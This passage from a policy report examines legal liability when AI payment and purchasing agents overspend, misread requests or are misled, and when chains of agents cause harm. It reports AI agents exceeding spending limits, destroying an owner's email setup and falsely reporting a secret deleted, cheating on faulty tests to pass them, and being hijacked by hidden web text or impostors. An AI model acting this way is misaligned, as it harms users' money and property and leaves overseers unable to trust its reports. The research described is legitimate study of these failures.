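| Exceeded instructions | The agent ignores her limit and buys a $900 pushchair | At least $600 more than she agreed to spend |
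| Misread instructions | The agent stays within her limit but buys a non-refundable pushchair for toddlers | $280 |
| Misled agent | A shop falsely describes a pushchair as suitable for newborns, or hidden text on a web page makes the agent pay a fake shop | $280 |

The agent cannot pay. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) points out that nobody can hold an agent legally responsible under existing US law. The loss therefore falls on the mother, her bank, the agent provider, the merchant or an insurer. The bank has little evidence to tell the four cases apart, because in each one it receives the correct password and an instruction to pay.

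### What Regulation E protects

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 protects US consumers who pay electronically from a bank account, including with a debit card. Regulation E, which contains the detailed rules, defines a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it.

The definition has an exception for people to whom the consumer gave an "access device", meaning a card, code or other means of access to the account. The bank can treat their transfers as authorised until the consumer tells it that they no longer have permission. *AI in banking*, a blog post by the banking software company Backbase, gives the example of a customer who hands a friend his card to buy a sandwich. If the friend buys a Tesla, the bank does not have to refund the customer. Regulation E's official commentary applies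 the same rule to family members and co-workers who exceed their authority.

After the theft of a card or password, the consumer's share of the loss depends on how quickly she reports it.

| When she tells the bank | The most she can lose |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning of the theft | $50 |
| Later, but within 60 days of the bank sending a statement that shows an unauthorised transfer | $500 |
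| After those 60 days | No fixed limit on later transfers that a prompt report would have prevented |

If the mother reports the $900 theft within two business days, she loses at most $50 and the bank bears the rest. If she reports it later, she can lose up to $500, but only if the bank shows that an earlier report would have prevented the extra loss. If the thief took everything before she noticed, she still loses at most $50.

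A customer's carelessness does not raise these limits. According to the official commentary, even a customer who writes her PIN on her debit card keeps her protection. The bank therefore couldn't refuse a refund just because a customer gave her password to a provider with poor security.

If the dispute goes to court, the bank has to prove that the transfer was authorised. The Act also prohibits any agreement that waives a consumer's rights under it, so a clause that made the mother bear the whole loss from the $900 theft would be unenforceable, however clearly the bank had worded it. A bank may still promise more than the Act requires.

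The toner company has none of these rights, because the Act covers only accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes. Citi's *Terms & Conditions*, in a version from before the bank's November 2026 change, make business customers responsible even for unauthorised access by outsiders who use their codes.

### Does the exception cover an AI agent?

*Bankerna* (Colliander, 2026), an article in the Swedish business newspaper Realtid, reports that no regulator or court has yet decided whether an AI agent counts as someone the customer gave access to. The answer matters most when an agent exceeds its instructions.

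Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, so the agent is not a person, but the bank could argue that the agent's provider is. The mother would then have given an organisation her password, and she would bear the loss from its software's overspending until she notified the bank. The bank could also argue that the agent is only a tool, like a web browser. She would then have initiated the transfer herself and would again bear the loss, because the regulation's definition of an unauthorised transfer covers only transfers that somebody else initiates.

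Her best reply depends on how she gave the agent access. A password lets its holder do almost anything she can do. If she had instead given the agent a token that worked only for payments up to $300, she could argue that she never provided the means to spend $900. The bank might answer that she still benefited, since she has an expensive pushchair.

The customer might also have a claim against the agent provider. Regulation E can treat a company as a financial institution if it issues an access device and agrees to provide electronic transfers. A provider that issues its own payment credential, instead of using the customer's password, may therefore have to investigate errors and refund unauthorised transfers itself. This could discourage providers from issuing their own credentials, even though that is the safer system.

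Regulation E is very unlikely to help the mother if the agent misreads its instructions but stays within its limits. She authorised it to spend up to $300, and the bank sent the right amount to the right shop.

Payments by a misled agent are harder to classify. A transfer is unauthorised if a criminal tricks a customer into revealing her password and then uses it himself, but it generally counts as authorised if he tricks her into sending the money. A payment that an agent makes because of a fake shop's product page resembles the second case. If hidden text takes control of the agent, the payment is closer to theft, because the criminal is in effect giving the payment instruction, though the bank would reply that the customer had given the agent access to her account.

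*Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026) calls the legal protections for an agent's mistakes "murky". Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation.

### Credit cards and the contract with the shop

A credit card would give the mother more ways to recover her money. The Truth in Lending Act limits her liability for unauthorised use to $50, and she can dispute a charge for goods that the shop did not deliver as agreed. She generally has to write to the card issuer within 60 days of the first statement that shows the charge. In some cases, she can also withhold payment over a complaint about the goods if she first tries to settle it with the shop.

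US law gives credit card users a right to dispute the quality of goods but gives debit card users no equivalent, although the card networks' own rules allow some refunds. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) also notes that credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for disputing an agent's purchase. The difference is greatest when a shop misled the agent. If a fake shop sends nothing, a credit card customer has a clear statutory claim.

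A credit card protects the cardholder less when an agent exceeds its instructions. A charge is unauthorised only if whoever used the card lacked even apparent authority, meaning authority that an outsider could reasonably infer from the cardholder's conduct. In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), a man lent his card to a business associate and, by his account, told him to charge no more than $500. The associate charged about $5,300, and an Alabama appeals court held the cardholder liable. To a merchant, an agent with a stored card looks similar to that associate, unless the payment carries a limit that the merchant can see.

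Even if the bank owes her nothing, the mother might be able to cancel the purchase, but not just by showing that software made it. Nearly all US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which recognises contracts made by "electronic agents", including ordinary programs that act without human review. Such a contract can be valid even if nobody looked at its terms.

The same Act lets a person cancel a transaction if she made a mistake while dealing with a merchant's automated system, the system gave her no chance to correct it, and she promptly reports the mistake and returns the goods unused. This would help if she typed 10 instead of 1, but probably not if her own agent made the mistake, because the provision refers to an error by "the individual".

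Under general contract law, a court can sometimes cancel a contract if the seller had reason to know that the buyer was mistaken. An order for ten identical pushchairs for one household might alert the seller, but an order for a single pushchair of the wrong type would not. The buyer could also cancel if the seller lied about the pushchair, provided the buyer could find the seller.

She could also sue the agent provider. Competition Policy International's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) summarises an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, which expects plaintiffs to claim that an agent had a defective design or lacked adequate safeguards. Since January 2026, California has barred companies that develop, modify or use an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm on its own. She would still have to prove that the provider owed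 her a duty and breached it.

### UK and EU payment rules

Banks in the UK and the EU must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, though the customer may have to bear up to £35 in the UK or €50 in the EU. The bank must prove that the customer authorised the payment, and a record showing that someone used the correct password is not necessarily enough.

In Britain, unlike in the United States, a customer may have to bear the whole loss if she was grossly negligent in keeping her credentials safe. A bank could argue that giving a password to an unapproved agent is gross negligence, especially if the bank had warned her not to.

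Since October 2024, UK banks have also had to reimburse many people who were tricked by criminals into sending a bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally. The scheme might cover a transfer to a fake pushchair shop, but it is untested when the criminal deceived an agent instead of its owner. It does not cover card payments or disputes with genuine shops. The EU has no general equivalent. Negotiators agreed in November 2025 on new payment rules that would require refunds for customers deceived by criminals posing as their bank, but not for those deceived by a fake shop.

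European consumers are better off when an agent simply chooses the wrong thing. They can cancel most online purchases of goods within 14 days without giving a reason, even if the shop describes them as non-refundable. The mother could return the toddler pushchair and lose at most the return postage. US law has no general equivalent. The European right does not cover flights or hotel bookings for particular dates, so it would not help the family in Wagman's example, whose agent booked the wrong weekend.

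The table shows who would probably bear most of the loss under current law.

| Case | US bank account | US credit card | UK and EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | Bank | Card issuer | Bank, unless the customer was grossly negligent |
| Exceeded instructions | Probably the customer | Probably the customer | Unsettled, but she can return most goods |
| Misread instructions | Customer | Customer | Customer, unless she can return the goods |
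| Misled agent | Probably the customer | Shop or card issuer, if the goods do not arrive or match the description | Depends on the payment method and the type of fraud |

### The banks close their doors

In September 2026, a coalition of global banks warned that shopping agents could expose card details and weaken payment security (Revell, 2026, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*). The same month, Meta launched a personal assistant called Muse, which added to banks' fears that consumer agents would move large sums out of deposits.

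*Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that several banks restricted agents in October. On October 14, Bank of America told CNBC that it was limiting agents' access to consumer deposits while it worked out who is liable for payments that AI authorises. JPMorgan Chase told investors that it would block outside agents until its own tools to protect customers were ready. Citi did not allow outside agents to log in to accounts or make transactions there, though customers could still give certain providers read-only access.

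In *Scoop*, published by Axios on October 22, Madison Mills (2026) reported that major banks were alarmed to find outside agents operating inside customer accounts. In most cases, customers had given the agents their login details, which most banks' rules prohibit. Some agents had contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. Many banks could not tell whether a customer had directed the activity, and an executive at one bank said it struggled to distinguish authorised agents from rogue ones.

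The evidence that agents accessed the accounts is stronger than the evidence that they acted against their users' wishes. Mills relied on unnamed sources and did not report the number of incidents or the total loss. Morgan Stanley, which had begun blocking outside agents, said it had not observed any rogue ones on its platforms. But rogue agents are hard to count if banks often cannot tell whether a customer directed an agent.

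A dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity may determine whether websites can exclude agents that their users want to use. In March 2026, a federal court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity's shopping agent, which logged in to Amazon accounts at users' request. Competition Policy International reports that the court found users' permission was not enough because Amazon had not authorised the access. The case was before an appeals court in June. If the ruling stands, banks would have a stronger legal basis for blocking agents.

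### New terms for customers

Several banks then shifted their focus from access to responsibility. The table draws on Colliander, PYMNTS's *Citi Cautions Customers Against Using Third-Party AI Agents* (2026) and Wells Fargo's notice to customers.

| Date in 2026 | Bank | Change or warning |
|---|---|---|
| October 27 | JPMorgan Chase | Customers who let in an outside AI accept all risks and losses, even from unintended actions |
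| October 27 | Bank of America | Warned customers against giving login details to agents |
| Week of November 16 | Citi | Customers are responsible for agents that act on their behalf |
| Week of November 16 | PNC | Changed its terms on agents |
| By November 23 | Citizens | Emailed customers with a similar message |
| November 24 | Wells Fargo | Requests through an outside AI tool may count as the customer's own |

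*We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), Wells Fargo's own summary, says the bank "may" treat an AI tool's requests as if they came directly from the customer, who is responsible for managing the tool's access. Wells Fargo can also block particular tools. The agreement itself is stricter. *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a clause under which agents' instructions are "deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you, without further verification". Colliander reports that customers are also responsible for actions that exceed the authority they gave the agent.

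Much of this extends an older rule from people to software. The previous version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026), dated May 21, already made customers responsible for transactions by people they had authorised, including those they "did not want or intend", unless the law prohibited this. The bank could therefore argue that it treats customers no more harshly for an AI agent's mistakes than for a relative's. But a customer can question a relative and has probably known him for years, whereas she cannot inspect an agent's software.

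The most unusual new term concerns withdrawing an agent's permission. According to Colliander, Wells Fargo's customers must revoke an agent's authority in good time, keep proof that they did, and show it to the bank on request. They remain responsible until they notify the bank. The trade newspaper American Banker reported that Wells Fargo appeared to be the first bank to link a customer's responsibility to proof of revocation. A spokesperson said that customers can grant and withdraw permission outside the bank's systems, so the bank cannot always see when they do.

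That explanation is reasonable, but it does not settle what the law requires. Under Regulation E, the exception for people with access ends once the customer notifies the bank that transfers by that person are no longer authorised. She does not also have to prove that she withdrew the permission elsewhere. Suppose the mother tells Wells Fargo on Monday that the agent may no longer make payments, and the agent spends another $280 on Wednesday. If the exception covers agents at all, her notice should end it, even if she has lost the agent provider's confirmation email.

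Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, pointed out in American Banker that an agent may carry on even when the customer can prove she told it to stop. Changing the bank password would usually protect her better than keeping a screenshot of that instruction, and the bank would have its own record of the change.

Wells Fargo and JPMorgan both limit their terms to what the law allows, so those terms cannot remove Regulation E's protection against stolen credentials. A clause that treats every instruction from an agent as authorised shouldn't relieve the bank of its burden of proof in a case the Act covers. But a customer who reads only the agreement may conclude that she has no claim and never ask for a refund.

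### Are the banks protecting customers or themselves?

Banks have good reasons to be cautious about agents. Panellists quoted in American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* said that banks' defences were built to recognise humans. Software that uses a customer's password looks much like the customer, and a bank that has to refund unauthorised transfers has a strong interest in knowing who is making them. Bank of America wants a person to approve each transfer before money leaves an account, and says it is working with agent providers so that customers do not lose track of funds an agent has moved.

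Blocking agents also protects the banks' profits. The average US checking account pays 0.1 percent interest, so a $10,000 balance earns about $10 a year. An agent that moved the money to an account paying 4 percent would earn the customer $400 a year. Albu cites an estimate by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo that paying 3 percent on deposits that now earn nothing would cost JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings. The economist also warned that losing cheap deposits could weaken banks' ability to lend.

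Colliander reports that Luca Cian, a professor at the University of Virginia, told Wired that banks are locking out other companies' agents while building their own. The banks' motives do not make the security concerns false, but they are a reason to treat the restrictions and the new terms differently. A restriction that works prevents the mother's loss, while a clause that makes her responsible only moves the loss to her and gives the bank less reason to prevent it.

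Civic Shout's October 2026 petition, *Tell Big Banks*, calls on banks to require explicit approval before an agent moves money, allow immediate revocation, and promptly investigate unauthorised transactions. But Kacy Kim, a marketing professor at Bryant University, told Wired that consumers approve goals rather than each click.

Regulators initially said little in public. Albu reports that some privately welcomed the restrictions, while officials thought the law might need to clarify how customers authorise agents and who is liable for errors. The Federal Reserve declined to comment. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that federal banking agencies had left agentic AI out of their guidance that year, and that state attorneys general urged Congress in September to take the opposite approach.

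*Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported on December 7 that regulators were examining banks' policies on liability for agents. The next day, *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that California was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses to customers who gave agents access to their accounts. The investigation does not establish that the banks' new terms are unlawful.

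### Why the EU's product liability law does not fill the gap

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems that run on a provider's servers. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. A person harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving carelessness, but must still prove the defect, the harm and the link between them. A court can presume some of this when the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

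The directive covers death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that the victim does not use professionally. It does not cover purely financial loss. If the mother's agent picks the wrong pushchair, she can't use the directive to recover the €280 she paid for it. If the pushchair then injures her newborn, she might have a claim for the injury against the agent provider as well as the pushchair's manufacturer, provided she can show the agent was defective.

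Without the limit, software companies could have to pay for missed flights, bad investments and lost business on a scale they could not predict, even when they were not at fault. The directive leaves such claims to national law, under which the claimant usually needs a contract or proof of fault. US product liability law generally excludes purely financial loss too.

In the stolen credentials case, payment law therefore helps an EU customer much more than the directive. When an agent overspends, misreads a request or acts on a false product page, the customer has to rely on her right to return the goods, her contract with the provider or national fault rules. The European Commission proposed a separate directive that would have made it easier to prove fault in claims involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

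### Four rules for dividing the loss

Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, identifies five parties that could bear the loss when an agent stays within its budget but fails to do what the user wanted: the user, who may have been vague; the provider, whose model may have misread the request; the merchant, whose agent may have secured terms that were worse for the user; the platform that ranked the options; and the company that processed the payment. She notes that no rule currently determines which of them bears the loss, and argues that a rule should settle this in advance.

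| Case | Party best able to prevent it | Shift like the one for chip cards | Duty of loyalty | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | Provider if it stored the password badly; otherwise often the bank | Company that did not support secure credentials for agents | Rarely relevant | Covers theft |
| Exceeded instructions | Agent provider | Company that did not check the customer's signed limit | Provider, if it gained from the larger sale | Covers the excess; the insurer may claim it from the provider |
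| Misread instructions | Provider if the request was clear; customer if it was vague | No answer if everyone followed the standard | Provider, if a commission influenced the choice | Covers the loss only if the policy includes poor judgement |
| Misled agent | Shop that lied; provider or payment company if the shop was fake | Company that skipped a required check on the shop | Provider, if it took money to promote the shop | Covers the loss, but may attract fraud |

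To decide who should bear the loss, Wagman suggests asking who could prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Suppose a provider's agents make a million purchases a year and exceed the customer's limit once in every 2,000, at an average loss of $600. The losses total $300,000 a year. The provider could prevent them with a software check that costs $50,000 a year. If customers instead spent 30 seconds checking each purchase, it would take them more than 8,300 hours a year, worth about $167,000 at $20 an hour. The provider should bear the loss because its check costs less, and because it would otherwise have little financial reason to pay for that check.

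PYMNTS reported that a New York enforcement attorney, speaking on a panel at a banking conference in November 2026, similarly said AI providers should bear losses when their software exceeds its instructions. This rule suits the case of the $900 pushchair, since it is usually easy to establish whether the agent broke a $300 limit.

The rule is harder to apply to a misread request. If the mother wrote "suitable for a newborn", the provider was best placed to prevent the mistake. If she wrote only "a pushchair for my child", she could have prevented it by adding a few words, though the agent could also have asked the child's age. Deciding who should bear the loss requires her exact request and the agent's records, and a hearing could easily cost more than $280.

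**A shift like the one for chip cards**

In October 2015, the card networks changed who paid for certain counterfeit fraud in US shops. If a criminal used a copy of a chip card at a shop without a chip reader, the loss generally fell on the shop's side. If the shop had a reader but the customer's bank had not issued a chip card, the bank paid. Visa reported that counterfeit fraud at shops that had adopted chip readers fell 87 percent from September 2015 to March 2019.

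A similar rule for agents could place the loss on whichever company did not support signed mandates or secure agent credentials. This would encourage banks, merchants and providers to stop relying on passwords. The rule would also apply when an agent exceeds its instructions, so a merchant that ignored a signed $300 limit would bear the loss.

The rule worked for chip cards because it was easy to check whether a shop had a reader. It is harder to check whether an agent understood a request, and the rule doesn't determine who bears the loss if every company follows the standard and the agent still wrongly buys a toddler pushchair. Card criminals also moved online, where the chip could not stop them. Similarly, criminals who can no longer steal passwords from agents may put more effort into misleading the agents.

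Wagman proposes a duty of loyalty that would include disclosing payments from merchants. She compares it to rules that require financial brokers and advisers to disclose conflicts and act in their clients' interest. PYMNTS's *New York Regulators Examine the Business Behind AI Financial Advice* (2026) reports that the state's regulators already want to know who pays for AI assistants' recommendations of credit cards and bank accounts.

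A duty of loyalty is useful alongside a rule on losses but can't adequately replace one. It would help if the agent chose the toddler pushchair because its seller paid a commission, but not if a loyal agent misread a request or believed a convincing fake shop, or if a thief used a stolen password.

An insurer can pay the mother first and argue with the provider later. Tearsheet's *How American Express is fixing the weak link in agentic commerce* reports that American Express is introducing Agent Purchase Protection to extend its safeguards to transactions by AI agents. Insurance looks affordable for small, independent mistakes. If one purchase in 500 goes wrong and the average loss is $280, the expected loss is 56 cents a purchase, before the insurer's costs and profit.

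An agent may make the same mistake for many customers at once, though. If a faulty update makes it buy the wrong item for 100,000 customers in a morning, the insurer faces $28 million in claims. The insurer would probably require providers to test updates and release them gradually, which might prevent more losses than the policy pays for. Insurance could also make customers less careful and give criminals a reason to stage false claims, so a policy would need limits and some checking of claims.

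The best party to bear the loss differs across the four cases. The bank should normally keep bearing losses from stolen credentials, as US law requires, and recover the money from a provider that stored a password badly. The provider is the best party to bear the loss when an agent breaks a clear limit, and a dishonest merchant should bear the losses its lies cause. If the merchant has disappeared, the companies that let it take payments were usually better placed than the customer to check it. For small misreadings, automatic refunds funded by insurance may cost less than deciding who was at fault each time.

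Wagman doubts that the companies now writing payment standards for agents will adopt such rules themselves. They all benefit from shared formats for identity and payment, but each would prefer the loss to fall on somebody else.

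## Who answers when many agents are involved or no owner can be found?

So far, a single company or person has usually been in charge of the agent that caused a loss. But agents also deal with other companies' agents, and some can keep running after the person who started them has gone. Both situations make it harder to work out who should explain a harm and who should pay for it.

### A chain of three agents

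Suppose the toner company needs latex-free gloves for its first-aid kit. Its purchasing agent asks a second firm's agent for quotes, and that agent gets product details from a third firm's data agent. The data agent returns a record for some cheap gloves whose seller left the "material" field empty. The quote agent counts an empty field as a match, a rule its firm adopted because sellers leave so many fields empty. The purchasing agent buys the gloves for $30. A first-aider later wears them to treat a visitor who is allergic to latex, and the visitor's hospital bill is $12,000.

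| Agent | What its firm permits | What its own log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Data agent | Pass on sellers' records unchanged | It sent an accurate copy of the record |
| Quote agent | Offer any product whose record does not contradict the request | It found a product that passed its test |
| Purchasing agent | Buy first-aid supplies under $500 that the quote agent lists as suitable | It bought a listed product within its limit |

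None of the three logs contains an obvious error. An investigator can find the cause only by comparing the data firm's empty field with the quote firm's rule, and to do that she has to show that entries in the two companies' logs concern the same request. The toner company has no contract with the data firm and may have no right to see its log. Naming an accountable owner at each firm doesn't solve this, because each owner can truthfully say her agent did what it was allowed to do. The problem of many hands now extends across companies, and they have no common manager who can make them compare their logs.

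*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), calls this a "broken attribution chain". It recommends that companies whose agents work together share an identity system and a log that reveals tampering. Each company would also sign the records of its own agents' actions. A signature commits the company to its account of events but does not prove it true. With such records, an investigator could probably trace the gloves in an afternoon. She would still have to judge whether the quote firm was wrong to adopt its rule or the toner company was wrong to rely on it.

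An agent can also act on a permission that has since changed. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware, then realises it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent checked its authority only at the start of a negotiation that lasted several days, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The company could have prevented this by making the agent check again before committing. A marketplace could also allow a cooling-off period before deals become final. Where there is no such agreement, as on the open internet, the company has to rely on its own checks.

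### Whose instructions did the agents follow?

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when many people can talk to the same agents. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make six agents misbehave. The agents ran on Claude Opus or Kimi K2.5 and used the open-source software OpenClaw. They had email accounts, a chat service, long-term memory and wide powers over their own virtual computers. Each agent had an owner, who set it up and controlled its permissions, but other people could also message it.

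The agents carried out most requests from these other people unless they looked plainly harmful. One agent gave a researcher a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. The same agent refused an impostor who posed as its owner in one chat channel, then accepted him in a new channel, where it had no record of the earlier attempt. The impostor then got it to delete its own files and change who had administrative access.

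In a third case, a researcher asked this agent to delete an email containing a secret. The agent had no tool for this, so it wiped its owner's email setup instead, after asking the researcher rather than the owner for confirmation. It reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still on the provider's server.

Shapira and colleagues ask, without answering, whether the fault for the wiped email setup lies with the researcher who made the request, the owner who set no access controls, the software developers who gave the agent such wide powers, or the company that trained the model. Roles provide at least part of an answer. The owner could have required her own approval for deletions, and the developers could have made that the default. Outside an experiment, a stranger who did what the researcher did would also have to answer for knowingly approving the destruction of someone else's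 property.

Responsibility is harder to assign when a bad instruction passes from one agent to another. One agent adopted rules from a document that an outsider could edit, then followed harmful rules the outsider added later. It also shared the document with a second agent without being asked, and that agent's owner may never have heard of the outsider. In another case, communication between agents helped. One agent warned another that a researcher's requests looked manipulative, and both became more cautious.

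The study shows that these failures can happen but not how often they do. The researchers were looking for weaknesses, the software was at an early stage, and the agents had broader permissions than a careful company would grant.

### Why a named safety lead helped

People are less likely to act in an emergency when others who could act are present, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in teams of AI agents. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

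A single agent usually made safer choices than a team of one manager agent and eight programmer agents, all running on the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other Claude models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

To measure diffusion of responsibility, the researchers had another model read the transcripts of each run and record whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, whether any discovered that it would harm patients, and, if so, whether any tried to fix it. Across all the models, the single agent scored 24 points higher than the team. After the researchers controlled for these three answers, the difference shrank to 4 points, so the behaviours explained about 84 percent of it.

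The researchers then tried to close the gap. A group chat helped with some models but not reliably. Having agents review each other's work did not close the gap, and neither did telling all eight programmers that each was personally responsible for the whole program's safety. Making one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the team's score by 26 points on average. The gain was 32 points when the manager also wrote a safety requirements document.

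The failure of shared responsibility is especially relevant to companies that make a committee responsible for an agent. All eight programmers had been told to fix any safety problem they saw, but the job wasn't assigned to any one of them. The lead helped mostly by getting the team to test the program, notice harm and fix it, whereas the document seems to have made agents more cautious in their own parts of the work.

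The evidence has some weaknesses. The model that read the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its answers, although it had to support them with quotations. All five models tested were Claude models, and the lead alone worked unevenly on two of them. In a second task, building a news recommender, the gap between the team and the single agent was only 3 to 17 points, and the three behaviours consistently explained part of it for only one model.

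A safety lead that is an AI agent can't accept judgement or bear consequences, so a person still has to answer for the team. The method is also hard to apply to the glove purchase, because no agent has authority to change all three firms' software. The closest equivalent would be a contract that makes one firm responsible for testing the whole chain and obliges the others to fix the problems it finds.

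### Cheating that spreads from agent to agent

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied how an agent's conduct depends on what it sees other agents do. The 17 experiments involved six leading commercial models and 20,111 agents, each a single run of a model. The agents solved programming problems in which one of the automatic tests was faulty. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed the test or by reporting the fault. It could also cheat by writing code just to pass the test, which its instructions forbade.

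| Situation | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| First round in a team, before any teammate had submitted work | 33% |
| After seeing only honest work from teammates | 4% |
| After seeing a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" | 94% |
| After an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat | 34% |
| In a network of 256 agents, with a cheating neighbour | 44% |
| In the same networks, with no cheating neighbour | 2% |

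The difference between the first two rows came from one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. Among agents in teams that weren't given the sentence, only 4 of 68 cheated.

If the last agent in a chain submits a cheat, its deployer should answer for it, but blaming that agent alone would miss most of the cause. Someone wrote the sentence about acceptance, someone supplied the faulty test, and someone ran the system that marked an earlier cheat as accepted and showed it to other agents. If the company replaces the last agent but leaves the record of that earlier cheat in place, the new agent will probably cheat too. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying only from 96 to 68 percent, so removing the cheat from view may work better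 than labelling it.

Warnings from honest teammates helped most when they came early. After one warning, 20 percent of agents cheated if the earlier cheat was unlabelled in the record, but 82 percent cheated if it was marked as accepted. A company that learns of a bad shortcut should therefore tell its partners before their systems approve it.

The deployer of the last agent can't excuse its cheating simply by saying that other agents cheated too. The choice of model matters, since Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Handing the work to a new agent also reduced cheating. On a new problem, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation cheated again. When a new agent took over with only written notes, 39 percent cheated, close to the 32 percent among agents that had seen no cheat.

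These results may not apply to purchasing, because every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat.

### Can a formula divide responsibility?

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, propose calculating each party's share of responsibility. Their term "explicit provenance" refers to records, kept throughout a system's life, of how each component and company contributed to a result. They set three conditions. Quantifiability means investigators can measure each party's contribution. Traceability means these measurements rest on verified records of what happened and what each party knew. Interventionability means the records build up while the system is running, so that someone can stop the system before the harm becomes irreversible.

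In simplified notation, the contribution of a party p is:

K_p = P(harm) - P(harm without p's decisions)

Its share of responsibility, R_p, is proportional to K_p × F_p. F_p is 1 if a reasonable company in the same role could have foreseen the harm, and 0 if not. All the shares, plus any share that falls to institutions such as standards bodies, must add up to 1.

Suppose the glove purchase, as it was actually made, created a 10 percent chance that someone would be injured. This figure and those below are invented. The example assumes that every firm could have foreseen the harm and that institutions bear no share of the responsibility.

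| Firm | Decision removed | Chance of injury without it | Contribution | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data firm | Passing on an incomplete record | 2% | 8 points | 40% |
| Quote firm | Counting an empty field as a match | 2% | 8 points | 40% |
| Toner company | Buying without confirming the material | 6% | 4 points | 20% |

If a court divided the $12,000 hospital bill in these proportions, the data firm and the quote firm would each pay $4,800 and the toner company $2,400. If the data firm could not have foreseen that anyone would treat an empty field as a match, it would pay nothing, the quote firm would pay $8,000 and the toner company would pay $4,000. A judgement about foreseeability can therefore matter more than the measurements.

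The measurements are also hard to obtain. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe K directly and suggest estimating it by replaying events with one decision changed. For the gloves, this would require access to the versions of three companies' agents that ran that day. The formula sets the ratio between the firms' shares but not the size of the institutional share, which someone has to decide separately.

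The formula has a more basic problem when either of two causes would have been enough. Suppose two quote firms had both recommended the gloves, and the toner company would have bought them on either recommendation. Removing either firm's decision alone would change nothing, so the formula would give both a contribution of zero. US courts generally avoid this result by treating each sufficient cause as a cause.

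The paper's experiments test whether software can predict from an agent's first steps that its task will fail. The software did much better than chance on four sets of tasks, which could help someone intervene in time. But the experiments do not test the division of responsibility. An error message may predict failure without causing it, and the software does not measure what would have happened if one company had acted differently. In the paper's worked example, the researchers themselves decide that a poor search query counts against the developer of the search tool.

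### Joint liability

Under joint and several liability, the visitor can recover her whole $12,000 hospital bill from any company that is legally liable for the injury, however responsibility is divided among the companies. That company can then seek contributions from the others. The rule resembles Kiener's view that each contributor answers for the whole harm, but it applies only to companies that the law holds liable, for example because they were careless or supplied a defective product.

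The difference is greatest when one company can't pay. Suppose the data firm is bankrupt. If each firm owes only its own share, the visitor receives $7,200 and bears the remaining $4,800. Under joint liability, she can collect the full $12,000 from the toner company, which can recover $4,800 from the quote firm. The toner company might then bear $7,200, even though it was only 20 percent responsible.

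Joint liability can be harsh on a careful company with plenty of money. Such a company might refuse to deal with small suppliers or require them to carry insurance. Many US states have restricted joint liability for reasons like this, often by exempting defendants with a small share of the fault. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive keeps joint liability where several companies are liable for the same damage.

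Joint liability suits chains of agents because the visitor would struggle to reconstruct what happened. The companies have the logs, and the one that pays first has a strong reason to obtain the others' records. Provenance is then most useful for dividing the cost among the companies after the visitor has been paid. A victim can be compensated without calculating each company's exact share, although Hu and colleagues argue that explicit provenance is necessary for responsible agentic AI.

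### When the owner is dead, hidden or dissolved

The law usually provides a successor when an owner disappears. An executor manages a dead person's property, and a liquidator winds up a company. An agent becomes a problem when the successor does not know it exists or cannot control it. The toner company's agent would stop on its own because its authority expires at six each evening.

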